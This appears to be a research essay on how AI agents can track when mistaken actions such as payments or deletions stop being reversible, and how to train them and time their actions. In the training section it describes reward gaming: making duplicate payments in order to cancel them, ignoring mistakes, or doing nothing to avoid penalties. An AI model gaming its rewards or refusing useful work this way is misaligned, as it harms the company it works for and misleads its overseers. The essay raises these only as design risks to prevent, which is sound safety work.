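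The overall figures combine missed deadlines with actions taken too early, so they do not give a rate for missed deadlines alone. The models also only gave advice, whereas an agent with tools might check a payment's status and find that it was too late to cancel.

Agents that look up the time can still ignore it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with simulated users who return to a conversation long after a planned event. In one case, the agent's notes list a medical check-up on 6 May and the need to fast beforehand, and the user asks on 5 June how to plan the evening. When the question gave no date, the four models that wrote out their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations that took place after the event.

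In 346 such answers from the four models, across several ways of supplying the date, the reasoning almost always included the fact that the event had passed. Even so, 116 of the answers included advice to prepare for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. When the models had a clock reading, the number of answers that treated the event as still to come rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

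The error disappeared in all five models when Su and colleagues stated that the event's date had passed. Stating the elapsed time helped less. It corrected 46 per cent of the missed violations in one set of scenarios in *Before You Continue* and barely helped in TicToc. A likely reason is that a model given the elapsed time still has to compare it with the rule. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different tasks and models, but it suggests that a payment tool should return "cancellation closed at 4.30 p.m." as well as the time of the payment.

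Telling a model that a date has passed can lead it to assume that the planned event took place. When Su and colleagues did this, 54 per cent of the answers contained wording associated with a completed event, some of it hedged, although the notes did not show whether the user had attended. Similarly, an agent told that the cancellation period has ended might assume that the supplier has the money, when the bank may still be holding it.

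A tool can't produce such a message for a window that ends with an event, such as a customer reading an email. The agent has to watch for signs of that event, such as a reply or a read receipt, and act before they appear. Gaia2's cab task tests part of this by requiring the agent to watch for a reply as well as track the time.

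## How agents can learn that recovery windows close

An agent can learn about a recovery window from training, or from its tools if they provide the closing time. Few tools currently have a standard place to put it.

### What tool descriptions leave out

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software. A tool's operator can attach four yes-or-no hints to its description. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the hints cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Many tools come without any hints, and the agent's software should assume the worst wherever one is missing.

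None of the hints gives a deadline. A careful company would have marked Railway's `volumeDelete` command as destructive both before and after Railway added the 48-hour delay. The hints mostly help software decide whether to ask a person before a call and are of little use after a mistake.

Hints also describe the tool rather than the individual call. Amazon's S3 delete command can remove a file permanently or only hide it, depending on the customer's settings, and a fixed hint can't reflect that. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether tools should attach hints to their replies, and whether software should work out some hints when the call is made. The group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, allows it to make recommendations but not to change the standard.

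Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which summarises the July 2026 revision of the standard, lists no new hints. The revision requires an expiry time, in milliseconds, on some results that software may store, such as the list of available tools. MCP can therefore specify how long information stays fresh, but it has no standard way to specify how long an action stays reversible.

A company that runs both the agent and the tool can add a deadline for undoing an action to the tool's results, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows extra fields with custom names. For example, its payment tool could return an `undo_until` time with every payment. Software from other companies would ignore the field.

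The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. A tool that needs to connect two calls now gives the agent an identifier, which the agent passes back later. If a payment tool requires this identifier to cancel a payment, the agent has to keep it, but software that condenses long transcripts could discard it before the cancellation window closes.

### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi offer a more detailed set of labels, called Reversibility Classes. They sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes, each with a suggested policy.

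| Class | What recovery involves | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | 333 | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further action makes up for the effect at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
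| R4 | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | 115 | Never act without permission |

Waghmare and Sufi translated MCP's hints into classes to compare them with the registry's. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. It was more severe for 85 of them and milder for 33. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for tools whose effects someone can make up for, so those tools always end up in the wrong class.

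Some of these differences would change what an agent may do. If a company required approval for tools at R2 or above, classifying them by the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41 others.

The registry is a draft prepared with AI assistance, and it may be wrong in some of these cases. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were more severe. Such labels are hard to agree on even when nobody considers time.

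In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a tool's record can include an undo window, though the field is optional. A company that saves a copy before each change can also lower the tool's class, but it must then state how long it keeps the copy. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a copy expires. If a tool is in R1 only because the company keeps copies for 30 days, an agent that still relies on that label 31 days after a change will promise to undo a change that it can no longer undo.

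### Leaving time out on purpose

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues assign each tool a fixed class before the agent starts. They study users who change their request while the agent is working. Their system looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that the agent can't reverse exactly. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after, and makes a new plan. In simulated tasks, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for starting again, and a language model judged the results about equally good.

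Zhai and colleagues treat elapsed time as already spent and give it "no role in rollback decisions". This is reasonable if classes never change. But when a bank is about to send a payment, ignoring elapsed time can lead the agent to undo things in the wrong order.

Suppose a user calls off a company dinner after an agent has booked a restaurant and then paid a deposit to a florist. The agent can cancel the booking free of charge for a week, but doing so takes ten minutes, and the bank will send the deposit in five. Zhai and colleagues' procedure goes from the oldest affected action to the newest, so the agent would cancel the booking first and miss the chance to stop the deposit. Going from newest to oldest would work here but would fail if the agent had paid the florist first. The agent should start with the action whose window closes soonest, unless it is too late to undo that action or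 another repair has to come first.

### Counting down to the next deadline

*Revoco*, an open-source project that adds undo steps to agents' tools, tracks when recovery windows close. Before an agent acts, Revoco plans the undo step and saves the current state. It can then report how long remains until the next window closes. In the developer's example, three of five actions are still recoverable, and the first window closes in four minutes. Of the other two actions, one never had an undo step and the other has one that can't run.

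The countdown ends when the undo option disappears, so an agent still has to subtract the time it takes to process the undo. Four minutes is enough to restore a file, but not to cancel a payment if the bank takes an hour to respond.

*Revoco* also handles recovery windows that close when a particular event happens. In the personnel software Workday, for example, a company can withdraw a change until payroll runs, and in SAP's accounting software it can reverse an entry while the accounting period is open. *Revoco* lets a company attach such conditions to an undo step, and it can check some of them before the agent acts. If a condition has already failed, *Revoco* treats the action as harder to undo and can ask a person to approve it. The company has to write the check itself, for example by connecting the payroll calendar.

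*Revoco* runs drills to test whether an undo step works. In each drill, it performs the action on a disposable test item, runs the undo step and compares the result with the original state. This catches undo steps that report success but restore nothing. If a drill fails or its result is too old, *Revoco* stops treating the action as reversible.

Testing an undo step right after the action doesn't show whether the step would still work weeks later. To test a 30-day window, a company could delete a small test file every day and try to restore the ones it deleted 29 and 31 days earlier. If both files come back, the real window is longer than the stated one. If neither does, the agent has been wrong to count on having 30 days.

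The evidence that *Revoco* works comes from its developer. In the developer's benchmark of 57 simulated scenarios, it prevented or reversed the damage in 15 of the 18 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 39 legitimate scenarios. When the developer first added legitimate tasks from an outside dataset, the false-alarm rate was 16.2 per cent, partly because the developer had guessed the names of some tool inputs and used the same guesses in the software and the tests. The developer fixed these errors, but only one of the eight sets of undo steps, for files and code on a computer, has run on a real system. The other seven, including those for Workday and SAP, are based on the vendors' documentation.

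### Whether better information is enough

An agent may know about a mistake and still not repair it. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models by having them continue from 129 situations saved just after an agent had made a mistake. The models corrected 2 per cent of the mistakes without help. The rate stayed at 2 per cent when the researchers told the models that an earlier action was wrong, and when the researchers also identified that action. It rose to 11 per cent when the models also received a description of the mistake and guidance on repairing it. For the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the rate rose from 21 to 43 per cent.

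These rates include mistakes that nobody could have fixed, and the help was not about deadlines. Still, they are some evidence that a tool should return the undo steps along with the deadline for using them. A payment tool might return the time by which a cancellation must reach the bank, the command that sends it, how long the bank usually takes to answer, and what to do if the bank refuses.

### What existing training covers

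No published study appears to have trained language-model agents on recovery windows that close, and the simulated tasks that researchers use contain few examples of such windows. Dokme and colleagues checked each step of 30 runs from one set of tasks to find when each mistake became impossible to fix. In nine runs, the mistake was impossible to fix as soon as the agent made it. In 14, it was still fixable at the end, and in the other seven they could not tell. They found no run in which a mistake was fixable at first but not later, so an agent trained on such tasks could conclude that a mistake is either fixable forever or not at all.

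Rewarding an agent for completing its task may not teach it to recover either. In another set of tasks, involving everyday apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place, such as a duplicate payment.

Some studies have trained models to work within a time limit. *Timely Machine* (2026) used reinforcement learning with time budgets, and its model finished on time notably more often than one trained only on examples. Reinforcement learning without a time limit did not produce comparable strategies. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that the method rewards models for using the whole budget. An agent that has three hours to cancel a payment should not learn to use all three.

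*Engagement Process* (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and within a length limit, and 0 otherwise. It measured time by counting the tokens the model generated. This suits a model that only has to think, but an agent that waits three hours for a supplier's reply generates no tokens in that time.

In *Learning to Undo*, a program learns to move through a small grid, and an undo step puts it back where it was if a move turns out much worse than expected. In a task where the program has to walk along a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent. But the undo step comes immediately and always works, so the program has no reason to learn that an undo could come too late.

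Training can improve how language models use time, as Cheng and colleagues found with outdated information. Two older ideas from reinforcement learning show what training on recovery windows would need.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo and colleagues, 2018) argues that a program with a deadline needs the remaining time as part of its input. In one example, the program can stay where it is for no reward, or jump to another place for a reward of 1. Each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. A program can't learn this plan without the remaining time, because its input is the same at every step before the jump.

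*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated robots to do a task and then return to their starting position. While learning to return, each robot also learned to estimate how likely it was to succeed from a given position. If the next action would make a return too unlikely, the robot stopped and went back, a step called an early abort. As a result, the robots needed fewer resets from outside. The estimate assumes that the return starts at once. For a payment, it would also have to depend on how many hours have passed, a problem that Pardo and colleagues' idea addresses.

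### A possible training design

A training programme for recovery windows could combine these ideas in three parts. Nobody has tested this combination.

The agent would work in a simulation with its own clock. The bank sends payments at set times, the trash empties on schedule, and simulated customers read their mail at random moments. The clock advances while the agent reasons and while its tools run, and it jumps ahead between sessions, so an idle weekend takes no real time to simulate.

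The training episodes would come in pairs with the same invoice, supplier messages and number of turns, differing only in the elapsed time or a retention setting. If the best action differs between the two episodes, the agent can choose correctly in both only by using the time or the setting.

The agent's penalty would be proportional to the expected loss in dollars. When the agent starts a recovery, the simulation calculates the expected total loss from the remedy the agent chose, including the harm so far. If the agent chose the best plan still available, this loss is the recovery cost L(d). Using the expected loss instead of the actual one keeps the agent's score from depending on whether a simulated supplier happened to be helpful.

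The simulation needs an accurate closing point for each window. Dokme and colleagues counted a closing point as exact only if a repair demonstrably worked just before it and was provably impossible just after. Designers of a simulation could apply the same test to every window.

### One pair of episodes

Suppose the agent has paid the $8,000 invoice twice, and the company has the same remedies as in the earlier calculation. It can cancel the duplicate payment for free if it starts by hour 2, or recall it for $200 if it starts by hour 20. After that, it can only negotiate, which costs $2,000 on average.

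The agent notices the mistake after 1.5 hours in the first episode and after 19.5 hours in the second. If it asks for a cancellation in the second episode, the bank takes an hour to refuse, and by then it is too late for a recall.

| What the agent does | Loss if it notices after 1.5 hours | Loss if it notices after 19.5 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to cancel first | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
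| Always recalls the money | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Checks the time and then chooses | $0 | $200 | $100 |

The designers should choose start times just before and just after the best action changes. If the second episode started at hour 5, the agent could try to cancel, wait an hour for the refusal and still recall the money for $200. Trying the cheapest remedy first would then be the best plan in both episodes, and the agent could learn it without checking the time.

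In a common reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each episode several times, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Suppose the agent tries each remedy once in each episode. In the early episode, cancelling scores $100 above the average of the two attempts and recalling scores $100 below it. In the late episode, recalling scores $900 above the average and cancelling scores $900 below it. If training used these amounts directly, the late episode would outweigh the early one, and the agent might learn to always recall the money.

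Many versions of the method divide each difference by the spread of the scores within the episode, so both differences become 1. If the agent ignored the time, the early episode would push it towards cancelling as hard as the late one would push it towards recalling, and it would learn nothing on average. It could improve only by treating the two cases differently. But a $10 mistake would then count as much as a $10,000 one, so the designers would need to include expensive mistakes more often.

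A pair of episodes can also differ in a setting. Suppose an agent deleted a file eight days ago, and the service keeps deleted files for seven days in one episode and 30 in the other. The agent should restore the file in the 30-day episode, but in the seven-day episode it should stop trying and rebuild the file from another source. The agent has to look up the setting, which takes a little time, and the training rewards this because the look-up prevents a larger loss.

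When an event closes the recovery window, both episodes can show the same time. If the order in Canonaco and colleagues' shopping example has shipped in only one of the two episodes, the agent has to check its status before choosing between cancelling and returning. When the agent can't check, as with many emails, designers should randomize when the event happens, so that the agent learns how the risk grows rather than a deadline that doesn't exist.

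### Deadlines that go out of date

An agent could memorise the recovery windows it sees in training. If every simulated trash folder kept files for 30 days, the agent might assume 30 days everywhere. Such knowledge can also quickly become wrong, as it did when Railway went from having no recovery window to having one of 48 hours.

To keep an agent from relying on memorized retention periods, designers can draw the period at random for each episode and include periods that contradict the service's public documentation. They can then test the agent by changing only the retention setting. If the agent tries to restore a file deleted eight days ago whether the setting is seven days or 30, it is relying on memory.

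Some episodes should make the current setting misleading. In Google's Cloud Storage, a longer retention period doesn't cover files already deleted. If the period is raised from seven days to 30 after an agent deletes a file, the agent might look up the setting on day eight and decide it can wait, although the file is already gone. It needs to find out which period applied when it deleted the file or, better, read the file's expiry date.

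Recovery can also be possible after the stated deadline, as PocketOS found when Railway recovered its data. A few training episodes in which a late request succeeds would teach the agent that asking is worthwhile when it takes little effort. These episodes should be rare, or the agent may start to count on late recovery.

### Turns used as a clock

Long conversations usually take more time than short ones, so an agent may learn to count turns instead of reading the time. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models they tested learned to do this.

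Pairs with equal numbers of turns help, but the agent could still learn to count turns from the rest of its training. The designers should also vary the numbers of turns and hours independently, so that some episodes have three turns over a weekend and others have 60 turns in ten minutes. In the invoice example, an agent that counted turns would try to cancel the payment on Monday and give up on cancelling it after ten busy minutes, and would lose money both times.

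To test the result, the designers can add 40 irrelevant turns to an episode without moving the clock, and the agent's choice of remedy should stay the same. They can also move the clock by a day without adding turns, and the agent's choice should then often change.

### Too much caution

An agent that is penalized for its mistakes can avoid them by doing nothing. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss from mistakes with a 24-hour window was $30 per payment. If the simulation has no penalty for unpaid bills, the agent scores best by never paying anyone, but if each unpaid bill incurs a $50 late fee, paying is better by $20. The simulation therefore has to penalize the harm from delays and refusals as well as from mistakes.

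Systems that block actions according to how reversible they are do face this risk. Kang and colleagues tested such a veto on six models in three kinds of customer service, and it raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Their system involves no training, but an agent trained only to avoid irreversible actions could behave the same way.

*RUBAS* (2026) trains agents using scores for helpfulness and three measures of safety, and reports that safety improved without a loss of usefulness. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to check each tool call before it runs, giving more weight to whichever kind of call, safe or unsafe, the model judges less accurately. The same weighting could balance episodes in which the agent should undo a payment against those in which it should leave the payment alone.

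Balanced training creates another problem because real mistakes are rare. Suppose the agent notices signs of a duplicate in 95 per cent of mistaken payments and in 5 per cent of correct ones. If half the payments in training are mistakes, a suspicious payment is a mistake 95 per cent of the time, and the agent learns to reverse it at once. If only 2 per cent of real payments are mistakes, a suspicious payment is a mistake only 28 per cent of the time. The agent would then be wrong in nearly three out of four reversals, and the company would have to explain to suppliers why it had reversed correct payments.

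The designers could correct this by ending the training with mistakes at a realistic rate, or by giving the correct payments more weight. Either way, some episodes should include a second invoice that looks like a duplicate but is for a real second order, and the training should penalize the agent for reversing it.

### Rewards that make mistakes pay

Rewarding an agent for successful recoveries would be dangerous because it could make mistakes just to undo them. If it earned a $50 bonus for each payment it cancelled in time, it could pay every invoice twice and cancel the second payment. Getting faster at recovery would let it make more of these mistakes.

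The charge avoids this because the agent can never gain from it. The best possible recovery reduces the loss to zero, which is no better than making no mistake. The simulation should also charge for the work of recovering, such as $40 for an hour of the bookkeeper's time, so that the agent does worse by making a mistake than by avoiding it, even if it undoes the mistake immediately.

However, an agent that is charged only when it starts a recovery can avoid the charge by ignoring the mistake. The simulation should therefore check at the end of each episode for mistakes the agent has left in place, and charge it the loss expected if the episode continued. For the duplicate payment, this might be $2,000 if the bookkeeper would eventually find it, or the full $8,000 if nobody would. Pardo and colleagues made the related point that when a training run stops only for convenience, the program should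 still account for what would have happened next.

An agent could also start a recovery early to lock in a low charge and then fail to finish it. The simulation should count a recovery as started only when the agent takes a necessary step, such as sending the cancellation request to the bank, and should check the result at the end, because repairs don't always last. In one set of Dokme and colleagues' tasks, agents given repair guidance corrected the mistake in 84 runs but later undid their own correction in 13 of them.

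Many training episodes can begin just after another agent has made a mistake, so the agent being trained can't gain by causing it. If training adjusts the model only on what it does from that point on, the model also doesn't learn to imitate the mistake in the transcript.

An agent that does well in the simulation may still fail with a real service, where replies are less tidy and nobody has labelled the deadlines. A team could run a first test on a real service within two days. Azure lets customers keep deleted files for as little as one day, so the team could have an agent delete test files, bring it back after different numbers of hours, and check whether it restores the files that are still recoverable and stops trying to restore the rest.

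## When to act

An agent that knows how long a payment can be undone can also use that knowledge to decide when to pay. In the earlier calculation, an $8,000 payment had an expected loss of about $30 with a 24-hour recovery window, four hours of handling time and an average detection delay of 12 hours. If the agent makes the same payment on Friday afternoon and nobody checks it until Monday, the average delay might rise to 60 hours. The chance of missing the window would then rise from 19 to 72 per cent, and the expected loss would rise to about $115.

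Even $115 is too low if the office is empty, because the exponential formula behind it includes some chance that someone notices the mistake on Saturday morning. With nobody there to notice, the company can't reverse any mistaken payment made on Friday afternoon in time, and the expected loss is the full $160.

If the agent pays on Monday instead, the expected loss is $30 again. Waiting therefore saves about $85 per payment, or more if the office is empty, and it costs nothing if the invoice isn't due until Wednesday.

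### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general case for waiting in the 1970s, mostly with land in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when it makes sense to develop a natural area that nobody can restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

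The argument rests on three premises: information will arrive, it could change the decision, and acting now gives up the chance to use it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out with two periods. Let D be next year's benefit from developing the land and P the benefit from preserving it, both unknown today. An owner who waits can pick whichever turns out larger, and so expects E[max(D, P)], where E stands for the average over all outcomes. An owner who settles the matter today can only pick the option with the better average. The difference is the option value:

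E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as before.

The same calculation works for an invoice that looks like a duplicate. Suppose there is a 28 per cent chance that it is a duplicate, and payment would be final immediately. Paying a duplicate costs the company $2,000 on average, while rejecting a genuine invoice costs $300 in late fees and goodwill. If the agent has to decide today, paying has an expected cost of $560 and rejecting has one of $216, so it should reject. Asking the supplier first would avoid both mistakes, so the option value is $216, and asking is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than that.

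Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to business. In Fisher's version, a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether its product's price rises or falls. If the firm builds now, it gives up the chance to stay out if the price falls, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the factory's cost. The cost of an instant payment likewise includes the lost chance to hear back from the supplier.

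People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) describes an experiment in which subjects who expected more information before a later choice started with positions that were easier to reverse.

The theory holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to send a payment. When someone chooses an amount, the prospect of learning more can, in some models, lead them to commit more now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that such exceptions are rarer than earlier work suggested and probably unimportant in practice.

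### Where the premises fail

Waiting brings no information unless someone looks for it. If a payment sits in a queue from four on Friday to four on Saturday and then goes out unread, the company gains nothing from the delay. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about waiting when nobody can obtain the missing information. A hold should therefore end when someone has checked the payment, not after a fixed number of hours. Some information is available without waiting. The agent could have searched the ledger for other $8,000 payments to the same supplier, and would have found the first one despite the new number format.

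The information must also be able to change the decision. If the bookkeeper approves everything in the queue without reading it, the agent pays in every case and the option value is zero.

The third premise fits agents least well. A felled forest is lost immediately, but a payment with a 24-hour reversal window becomes final only when the window closes. An agent that pays now can still reverse the payment based on what it learns in the next 20 hours.

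Waiting can also mean missing an opportunity. Suppose the supplier takes 2 per cent off the invoice if the money arrives by Sunday. The discount is worth $160, and waiting until Monday reduces expected losses by only about $85, so the agent should pay on Friday. A 1 per cent discount would be worth $80, nearly the same as the benefit of waiting. In either case, it may be better to pay the bookkeeper $40 to look at the invoice on Saturday, so that the company keeps the discount and avoids most of the risk.

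The discount also illustrates the difference between two kinds of option value. Fisher treats Arrow and Fisher's measure as equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that they differ. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the value of waiting minus its cost. A check on Monday would still be useful to a company that had waited for it, but with $160 at stake the company shouldn't wait. An agent that considers only whether it could learn something useful will hold far too many payments.

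Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but lets warming continue. The closest case in an agent's work is the leaked password. At $50 an hour, the owner shouldn't spend a day confirming that a stranger received the password before replacing it.

Booking early often keeps the choice open. Suppose a hotel offers a room for $170 without refunds, or for $200 with free cancellation until the day before. The room may sell out if the agent waits to see whether the trip will go ahead, so it can book at the $200 rate and decide later. The flexible rate is cheaper on average when the chance of cancelling the trip is above 15 per cent, provided the agent cancels in time.

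### A rule for acting now

These cases lead to a fairly simple rule. Suppose someone will check the agent's work in c hours and would catch any mistake. The window is W hours and the handling time is r.

If c + r is less than W, the company can still undo a mistaken payment after the check. Holding the payment until the check would save only the work of reversing a mistake and any harm done in the meantime. If a reversal takes $40 of the bookkeeper's time and 2 per cent of payments are mistakes, reversals cost an average of 80 cents per payment. Delay almost always costs more than that, so the agent should pay now.

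If c + r is more than W, the check comes too late to undo the payment, and paying now has an expected loss of $160. The agent should then wait for the check unless waiting costs more than $160.

An agent should act when someone can check the result and undo it before the time limit. Otherwise, it should hold off and compare the harm from waiting with the expected loss from acting.

The rule gives the company's agent a timetable. If the bookkeeper checks the ledger at 9 a.m. every weekday, the only risky hours from Monday to Thursday are between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and a second check at 1 p.m. would remove that gap. The weekend hold starts after Friday's last check and ends at 1 p.m. on Sunday, because a payment made at 2 p.m. on Sunday is only 19 hours old when the bookkeeper checks the ledger on Monday.

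The agent can also check its own work, which makes c a minute or less. This catches slips such as a wrong digit. It works less well for the duplicate invoice, because an agent that mistook it for a new bill may well make the same mistake a minute later.

If the window for undoing an action closes when something happens, such as a customer reading an email, it has no fixed length, so the agent has to weigh the chance that the customer will read the email before anyone checks it. For most email, that chance is high enough to treat sending as final.

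### Holds, drafts and slower routes

When the check would come too late, the agent can often change the step instead of giving it up. It can prepare the payment and leave it in the company's queue for the bookkeeper to release, or save an email as a draft. Railway's 48-hour delay before it erases a volume works similarly, but it starts after the command and needs no decision from the agent.

A held step can go out of date. While the payment waits over the weekend, a colleague may pay the invoice by hand or the supplier may cancel it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between when an agent plans an action and when the action takes effect. In one example, an agent has read that a snapshot of some data is approved for release. An audit may then update the record and leave the approval in place, or a failed test may withdraw the approval. A guard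 that checks only whether the record has changed stops the release in both cases. For the invoice, the software should check whether it is still unpaid and still owed, and ignore a new comment in the file.

The agent can also choose a payment method that allows more time for reversal. The five banking days for reversing an ACH transfer don't include Saturday and Sunday, so a weekend uses up little of that time. A card payment can be disputed for months, but if the supplier adds a 3 per cent charge for cards, the charge is $240, more than the $115 the company stands to lose.

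If the agent acts now, it should immediately schedule the check for no more than W − r hours later. Agents sometimes fail to schedule later steps, so it is safer for the payment software to create the reminder.

### Putting the final steps last

An agent learns from each step of a task, but it can use what it learns only in the steps that remain. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and emails the customer a confirmation. If each booking fails 5 per cent of the time and the agent sends the email first, 14 per cent of the confirmations will be wrong. Sending the email last prevents these errors.

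*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces this order. The system makes refundable bookings at once, because it can cancel them later, and holds emails and transfers until the rest of the task has succeeded. While an email is held, the agent gets a reply saying that it is queued, and the agent should not tell the customer that it has been sent.

The researchers tested Atomix on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or timed out. Without protection, all 500 went out. A system that relied on compensating afterwards let 400 through. Atomix stopped all 500, and it released all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. But this result depends on correct labels. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails that should have been stopped went out.

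If a task has two steps that can't be undone, such as sending a payment and filing a form, no ordering removes the risk that the second will fail after the first has gone through. When the two possible half-finished results would be equally bad, the agent should start with the step more likely to fail, because if that step fails, the agent won't have taken the other one yet.

When several agents work at once, one agent's final step can depend on facts that another is still changing. *CoAgent* handles this by ranking the agents when they start. Most changes take effect immediately, and the system undoes and reorders them if they conflict. But it refuses any call to send external mail or make a payment until every agent with an earlier rank has committed its work, and then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. If one agent is correcting a supplier's bank details and a later-ranked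 one tries to pay that supplier, the payment waits for the correction.

The paper does not report the overhead of these holds separately. Its overall results come from ten pairs of conflicting tasks in office software and server maintenance, with ten trials each. CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and was about 5 per cent less likely to end in a correct state. Agents with no coordination were about 1.5 times as fast but got only 13 per cent of trials right. Any delay from holds in these tests is therefore included in the small difference between those two speeds, but a payment ranked behind a job that runs all day would wait all day. The first-ranked agent never waits, so the ranking determines which agents are delayed. A hold also protects only against changes by other agents, so it would not have stopped the duplicate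 invoice.

### Whether holds slow useful work

Holding payments delays all of them, including the 98 out of 100 that are correct. Measurements of software holds suggest that the delay is negligible. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, with four agents competing for the same orders, Atomix added no waiting time, compared with 112 milliseconds for a system that locked the whole workflow. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back all outward actions until it has checked the task as a whole. In the paper's tests, it caught all 45 risky workflows before they did any harm, while methods based on existing defences caught 14. The average task took about a quarter less time with the system than without it.

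But that figure leaves out the time spent waiting for human approval, which is most of the delay in the weekend case, where 4 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 65 hours. A hold may last milliseconds if it waits for other software but can last days if it waits for a bookkeeper.

The agent should hold fewer steps. Moving a payment from Friday to Monday lowers the chance of missing the window for reversing it by 53 percentage points. With a 2 per cent error rate, this saves a little over 1 per cent of the amount on average. If a weekend's delay costs the company $5 in extra work and annoyed suppliers, the hold is worthwhile for invoices above about $470. Smaller ones can go out on Friday. Holding payments is also useful only if the bookkeeper reads the queue, which is more likely when it is short.

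A hold also needs its own deadline, because Atomix can stall if another agent hangs, and a bookkeeper can fall ill. The company should decide in advance what happens if nobody has checked by then. For example, it could pay the invoice with a large discount and keep holding the others.

### Whether long windows make people careless

People may check less often when the window is longer. Suppose the company extends its window from 24 to 48 hours, and in response the bookkeeper takes an average of 24 hours to notice mistakes instead of 12. The expected loss still falls slightly, from $30 to $26, because the handling time hasn't also doubled. The company is worse off only if the average delay rises above 26.4 hours, which could easily happen. For example, if she switches from a daily check to a weekly one, the expected loss is $118.

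The agent could also become careless. If the bookkeeper keeps to her 12-hour average, the 48-hour window reduces the expected loss to $4. The agent's error rate would then have to rise more than sevenfold, to about 15 per cent, before the company lost as much as it used to. But at that rate someone would be reversing one payment in seven, and suppliers would notice.

The danger comes mostly from scheduling the check around the deadline. A company that gets a longer window should keep the check at nine o'clock and use the extra day for mistakes the check missed. It should also count all the agent's mistakes, including those undone in time, because otherwise a rising error rate would stay hidden until a mistake fell outside the window.

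## When to report a mistake

A company can count its agent's mistakes only if it hears about them, and the agent is often the first to see a sign of one. Suppose the agent looks at the ledger ten minutes after paying the $8,000 invoice and finds an earlier payment of the same amount to the same supplier. Both payments may be for one bill, or the supplier may have filled two identical orders. The agent can do four things:

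- investigate, for example by comparing the two invoices
- repair the mistake alone, by cancelling the payment
- stop the clock, which means taking a step that keeps a remedy available while somebody decides, such as putting the payment on hold
- report its suspicion to the bookkeeper

It can do all four, so what it mostly has to decide is the order.

### Why an early report helps

The main reason to report early is that the principal may be able to do things the agent can't. For example, the link that restores a deleted Railway volume goes only to administrators. The bookkeeper may know someone in the supplier's accounts department who will return the money after a phone call. A colleague may have a copy of a deleted file on a laptop.

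These remedies also have time limits. The bookkeeper goes home at five, her contact goes on holiday, and the laptop deletes its copy the next time it synchronises with the server. An agent that knows only its own deadlines will overestimate how long it can wait to report a mistake.

The agent also can't tell which of these remedies exist. So it should report a mistake even if it believes the mistake is beyond repair, since PocketOS got its data back by asking.

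The argument also assumes that waiting does more harm than a needless report, which is not always true. If comparing the invoices takes 20 minutes and the company can cancel the payment for another two hours, the company loses nothing by letting the agent finish. Waiting is harmful when a deadline passes during the investigation or when the damage grows by the hour, as with a leaked password. It is also risky when the agent doesn't know the deadline.

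### What false alarms cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's suspicion is right, f the cost of a false alarm, and x the extra loss from a real mistake if the agent investigates before it reports. If the investigation would settle the question, the agent should report first when:

p × x > (1 − p) × f

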